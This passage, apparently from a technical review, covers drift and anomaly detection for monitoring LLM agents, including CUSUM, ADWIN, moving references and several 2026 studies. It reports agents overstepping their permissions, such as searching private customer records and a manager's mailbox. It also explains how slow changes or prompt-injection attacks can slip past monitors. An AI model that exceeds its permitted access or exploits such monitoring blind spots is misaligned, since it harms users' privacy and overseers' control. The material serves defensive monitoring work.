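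At two of the four unexplained moments in the loom's record, the curves for current balance and apparent power rose and those for voltage stability and power balance fell. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stress on the motor. At another, the curves were nearly flat, which they describe as a stable state that might still hide a problem. Neither interpretation can be checked without inspecting the loom, and the flat curves would be consistent with almost any outcome.

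The computation is manageable for the loom, whose nine features need 180 extra scores per observation, but an activation with 4,096 coordinates would need 81,920. Path-based attribution takes much less computation because the detector already visits every node the attribution uses. At PySAD's default settings, half-space trees would need at most 375 small calculations per observation.

When attributions take little compute, a detector on a stream can also store one with every alarm, before its trees change. By the time someone reads an alarm the next morning, half-space trees may have replaced all their counts, and an online isolation forest may have merged the bins that isolated the session. An attribution computed then would explain the score the session would get from the updated trees, and that score might be too low to raise an alarm.

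## How normal changes over time

A streaming detector replaces its counts because normal behavior may change over time. Detectors that engineers fit once and never update face the same problem. A planned upgrade, a lasting fault and a slow attack can all shift the data in the same way, so a team has to decide which changes its detector should adapt to.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can be sudden, as when the billing company's switch to a newer model raised the typical session from 18 tool calls to 40. It can also be gradual, for example when developers learn to give the agent larger jobs and the typical session grows by one call a week. Drift can also recur, as when invoicing brings long sessions at the end of every month. A detector that no longer has data from the previous month-end flags those sessions again.

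| Change | Activations | Traces | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Old reference vectors no longer apply | Different numbers of calls, tokens and retries | Sudden |
| Fine-tuning | Vectors shift within the same coordinates | Depends on what the training changed | Sudden |
| New system prompt | Vectors shift at later tokens | Sometimes no visible effect | Sudden |
| New tool | Unfamiliar text in the context | Calls that no reference session contains | Sudden, then gradual as people adopt it |
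| New users | New languages, subjects and formats | New mixes of tasks | Gradual |
| Seasonal tasks | Familiar subjects return | Session lengths rise and fall | Recurring |

Software updates can also rename a telemetry attribute, which changes the features although the agent behaves exactly as before.

### Drifting from permissions

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean an agent exceeding its permitted data, tools, scope or time without an attacker telling it to. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The paper's benchmark detects this without reference data, using a rule that compares each tool call's name and arguments with a list of violations.

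An agent can drift in this sense while the data stay the same. On tasks designed to elicit violations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed a boundary in 57% of its runs, and every tested model's rate was stable from one set of runs to the next. An anomaly detector trained on those runs would treat the violations as normal. Conversely, the billing agent's jump to 40 calls is a large drift in the data but breaks no rule. If someone can list what an agent is permitted to do, that list is therefore a better check for overreach than an anomaly score.

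### Frozen, sliding and moving references

A frozen reference stays the same until someone replaces it. A sliding window keeps the latest observations, as some of the streaming forests do. A moving average stores only a running value:

new reference = (1 − a) × old reference + a × new observation

The weight a sets how fast the reference adapts. At a = 0.01, an observation's influence halves about every 69 steps.

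Updating the reference can hide a slow change. Suppose a feature rises by d at every step. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap between the observation and the reference, and the next observation widens it by d:

next gap = (1 − a) × gap + d

The gap grows until a × gap equals d, so it settles at d/a. With a = 0.01 and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, a rise of less than 0.03 standard deviations per step never takes the feature's level across the threshold. After 1,000 steps at just under that rate, the level has risen by almost 30 standard deviations.

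Individual observations vary around the level, so some cross the threshold anyway. If the level rises by 0.029 standard deviations per step, the gap settles at 2.9 and nearly half the observations would raise an alarm, which a team would notice. A slower rise is easier to miss. At 0.01 per step, the gap settles at 1 and the share of observations over the threshold rises from 0.13% to 2.3%. Over 1,000 steps, the team would see about 20 alarms instead of one, while the level rose by 10 standard deviations.

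This calculation assumes a fixed standard deviation. If the detector also updates the standard deviation with the same weight, it counts the steady gap as ordinary variation. Once both averages settle, the average score for a steady rise is at most about 1, however fast the rise.

A sliding window of w observations lags behind a steady rise of d per observation by d × (w + 1)/2, so a window of 199 lags as much as an exponential moving average with a = 0.01. After a sudden jump, the window adapts completely within 199 observations, while the moving average still has 13% of the jump left to absorb.

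A frozen reference causes false alarms when normal behavior changes. Suppose a new model raises a feature by two standard deviations and the change is acceptable. The share of normal sessions over the threshold rises from 0.13% to 16%. At 1,000 sessions a day, that means about 160 false alarms a day instead of one, until someone replaces the reference. The old reference can also hide faults. If 40 calls are now typical, an agent that makes only 18 may have stopped checking its work, but the detector will still score the session as normal.

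Old data can also make an agent look more reliable than it is now. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) describes this problem in panels of language models that discuss a question and settle on an answer. The method weights each model by its reliability on labelled questions. A model that behaves well during calibration and turns hostile later keeps its weight until someone refits the weights.

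The settings a and w control only how quickly the detector adapts, so no choice of either separates good changes from bad ones. Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues compared streaming detectors and found that, on real faults, slower forgetting only delayed when the detector classified the fault as normal.

### Testing for a change

Instead of letting the reference follow every movement, a team can test whether the data have changed and then decide what to do. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small departures in the same direction:

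S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the new value, μ is the expected average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. CUSUM raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. In the example below, all values are in standard deviations, with μ = 0, k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

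The alarm goes off at the seventh value, although no value comes close to 3. If nothing has changed and the values are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 340 values. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

With a frozen μ, CUSUM also catches the slow rise of 0.01 per step. Ignoring random variation, it raises an alarm after 78 steps, when the level has risen by only 0.8. If μ is itself a moving average, the sum grows only when the gap between the level and μ is larger than k. A rise slower than a × k, or 0.005 per step here, therefore goes undetected.

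ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs no expected average. It keeps a window of values between 0 and 1 and tries splitting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than ε, ADWIN discards the oldest values:

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here, σ² is the variance of the whole window, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. δ′ is δ divided by the number of values in the window, to account for trying many splits.

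Suppose 10% of the agent's calls fail in each of 50 sessions, and then 50% fail in every session. With δ = 0.05, ε is 0.56 after 20 of the new sessions, so the difference of 0.4 between the old and new failure rates is too small for ADWIN to detect a change. After 45 new sessions, ε falls just below 0.4 and ADWIN starts discarding the old ones. ADWIN can detect smaller changes with longer windows. With 1,000 sessions on each side and a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.04 would be enough.

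Neither test shows whether the new state is acceptable. The failure rate could jump to 50% because a password expired, or because a new tool reports every empty search as an error. ADWIN would treat the new rate as normal in both cases. The streaming isolation forest in Cao and colleagues' survey of isolation methods has a similar weakness. If a fault raises enough alarms, the forest is rebuilt, and the new forest treats the fault as normal.

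### Tests on language models

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether five change detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN, could detect when a language model got worse. The test used the known weakness that models can do worse when their own earlier replies stay in the conversation. On 48 maths problems revealed piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% from the user's messages alone but 69% when the conversation also included its replies.

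Şenol joined finished sessions into streams that switched from the better condition to the worse one. The detectors monitored measures of quality, such as whether consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other and how similar repeated replies are. Şenol set the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on streams with no real switch. The best combination of detector and measure found 6.7% of the switches, barely better than raising alarms at random.

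Part of the problem was that some measures improved as the model failed. In a second experiment, models tracked budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns, and every turn had an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers more consistently as the turns went on. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while the similarity of its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

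The reference data were also unsound, because accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns even in the conversations Şenol used to define normal, whose questions never got harder. When the detectors monitored accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. When they monitored the other measures, the detectors found at most 11% of the planned increases and decreases in difficulty within 33 turns.

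To remove the collapse, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy after turn 20 then averaged between 65% and 71%, depending on the model. A CUSUM on average accuracy still detected the planned changes in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

Some of these misses came from the monitor's design. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but some changes came at turn 34. A later version compared individual turns with turns 1 to 30, and detected changes in 14 and 15 of the 18 conversations. But it relied on accuracy, which a working system usually can't measure, and it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations with Llama. The same detector found changes in only 5 and 8 conversations when it used the coherence of the reasoning,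 which can be measured without knowing the right answers.

ADWIN at first raised no alarms because the code left the variance, σ², out of the formula for ε. In the example of failed calls, this would raise ε from 0.40 to 1.07, and two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Şenol corrected the code and repeated the affected analyses, but none of his conclusions changed.

A single conversation may simply contain too little data. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a test on a window average can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

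smallest fall = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √n

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the change, and n is the number of answers in the window. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points with 20 answers from one conversation. Pooling six conversations lowers it to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5.

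Those figures apply to one test at a fixed moment, but a monitor that tests at every turn has to be stricter to avoid false alarms. In simulations of the actual detectors, one conversation was enough to detect only falls in accuracy of about 50 points. Detecting a 20-point fall took six conversations, and detecting a 10-point fall took 18. The planned changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points.

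On the real conversations, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three patterns of planned change in both Llama and Gemma. However, each model had only two unchanged groups, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% even if neither group raised an alarm.

The lesson for the billing company is to pool sessions, for example by day, before testing for a change. The experiment is less informative about drift over months, because all its models were fairly weak and each conversation lasted only 100 turns, whereas a company would have thousands of sessions.

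### What one new tool did to a detector

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, measured what happens when developers change an application but not its detector. They trained autoencoders on normal runs of several multi-agent systems, using counts, timings and text embeddings. They then made two separate changes to a three-agent travel planner. The attacked runs contain malicious instructions.

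| Application | Attacked runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 25% |
| One agent's description reworded | 90% | 27% |
| Weather tool added | 100% | 89% |

With the weather tool, the detector caught every attack only because it flagged almost everything. Abbasi and colleagues' recurrent network had the same problem with unfamiliar tools. Rewording the description had little effect, but its content stayed the same, so a new instruction that changed what the agent does could still be as disruptive as a new tool.

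Solomon and colleagues recommend periodic retraining, which takes about five minutes on a GPU or a little over an hour without one. Collecting the data can take far longer. They generated more than 2,000 normal runs for each application, and a company with 100 sessions a day would need about three weeks to collect that many with the new tool. Retraining on a fixed schedule could also leave the detector nearly useless until the next retraining. It would be better to generate test runs with the tool and retrain on them before releasing it.

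The comparison doesn't include a detector retrained with the weather tool, so it is unclear how much retraining would have reduced the 89%. The detector was already flagging a quarter of normal runs before the change.

### Activation detectors after an update

A model update can affect an activation detector even if the agent's visible behaviour stays the same. The email detector described earlier reduces each activation to 50 numbers and flags the 1% of normal emails that are furthest from the mean. If the data are bell-shaped and fine-tuning moves every email's vector by four standard deviations in one of those 50 directions, the detector would flag about 21% of normal emails. Switching to a completely new model would make the detector's scores meaningless.

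Experiments are needed to show how far real fine-tuning moves the scores. The studies of activation detectors discussed earlier fitted and tested each detector on the same version of a model, so they don't measure how well an old reference works after an update. Naagarajan and Streif's advice to recalibrate for each deployment applies here too.

The company can rebuild this reference quickly if it has kept the 5,000 checked emails, by running them through the updated model and recording the new activations. Staff don't need to recheck the emails, but they need to check the updated model's answers if the detector is supposed to recognise normal reasons for an answer. Agent traces are harder to replace because the new agent has to redo the old tasks in an environment where it can safely use its tools.

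Another option is to read every trace with a separate model, as Yeh and colleagues did for one set of failures, and never change that model. The coordinates then stay the same when the company updates its agent, although the agent's behaviour can still drift.

### Updating a reference safely

One precaution is to store every reference with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and features that produced it. If a tenth of sessions use a new model during a trial, the detector can compare each session with the reference for the model it used. The company can also keep a separate reference for month-end work, and return to an older reference if bad sessions get into the current one.

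A team can also run a frozen and a moving reference side by side. The two scores together are more informative than either alone.

| Score against the frozen reference | Score against the moving reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Something new has just happened |
| High | Low | The moving reference has absorbed a lasting change |
| Low | High | Behaviour has returned to the old normal |
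| Low | Low | The session is ordinary by both standards |

After rising by 0.01 per step for 1,000 steps, the level would be only 1 standard deviation from the moving reference but 10 from the frozen one. A team that sees this pattern should find out what changed before freezing a new reference.

People can review a random sample of the sessions proposed for the new reference. If they read 60 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the sessions are bad. To lower that limit to 1%, they have to read about 300 and still find nothing wrong. A review of this size would find a common fault but could easily miss a rare one.

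Leaving every flagged session out of the reference data gradually makes the threshold too strict. Suppose a company rebuilds its reference data each month, leaves out all the sessions it flagged and sets the threshold to flag 1% of the rest. Even if normal behavior stays the same, the detector flags 1% of normal sessions in the first month, 2% in the second and 12% after a year. Reviewers therefore need to put harmless flagged sessions back into the reference data.

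*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) combines feedback on alarms with a test that every update must pass. Compass is a tool for coding agents such as Claude Code, and its reference is a list of 25 sentences describing good practice and 35 describing mistakes. It scores each user prompt by its average similarity to the three closest good practices minus its average similarity to the three closest mistakes, and a low score raises an alarm. Because Compass scores the prompt before the agent responds, it measures whether a request resembles a known mistake. It doesn't measure what the agent does, although Wang describes the target as "persona drift", in which an agent gradually forgets its user's instructions.

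The reference changes like this:

1. A user marks an alarm as right or wrong.
2. Compass multiplies the weight of each mistake sentence behind the alarm by 1.1 if the alarm was right and by 0.7 if it was wrong.
3. It adds the prompt to the list, as a mistake if the alarm was right and as good practice if it was wrong.
4. It tests the old and new lists on 100 labelled prompts and accepts the new one only if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005.

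Compass also records updates in a log designed to reveal tampering, so a team can trace how the list changed.

The test in step 4 is a sensible but weak safeguard. The 100 prompts, half good and half bad, form 2,500 pairs, so a gain of 0.005 means putting 13 more pairs in the right order. Each prompt belongs to 50 pairs, so a better score for a single prompt could be enough. Wang had also used errors on the same prompts to write ten of the mistake sentences, which raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.923. In the abstract, Wang reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but writes in the body of the paper that those results are still to come.

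A fixed test also can't measure improvement on work it doesn't contain. If the billing team starts using its agent for tax forms, an update that removes every false alarm about tax could leave the AUROC unchanged, and Compass would then reject it. Adding reviewed examples of the new work to the test would solve this, as long as the old examples stay in to catch updates that do worse on the old work.

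Wang has tested the feedback loop only on synthetic alarms and hasn't studied it with real users over time. There is even less evidence for the other policies. Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining but don't measure its effect. Neither they nor Wang nor Şenol use a working system to test versioned references, a frozen reference alongside a moving one, or human review before an update. The case for these three policies therefore rests on the arithmetic above.
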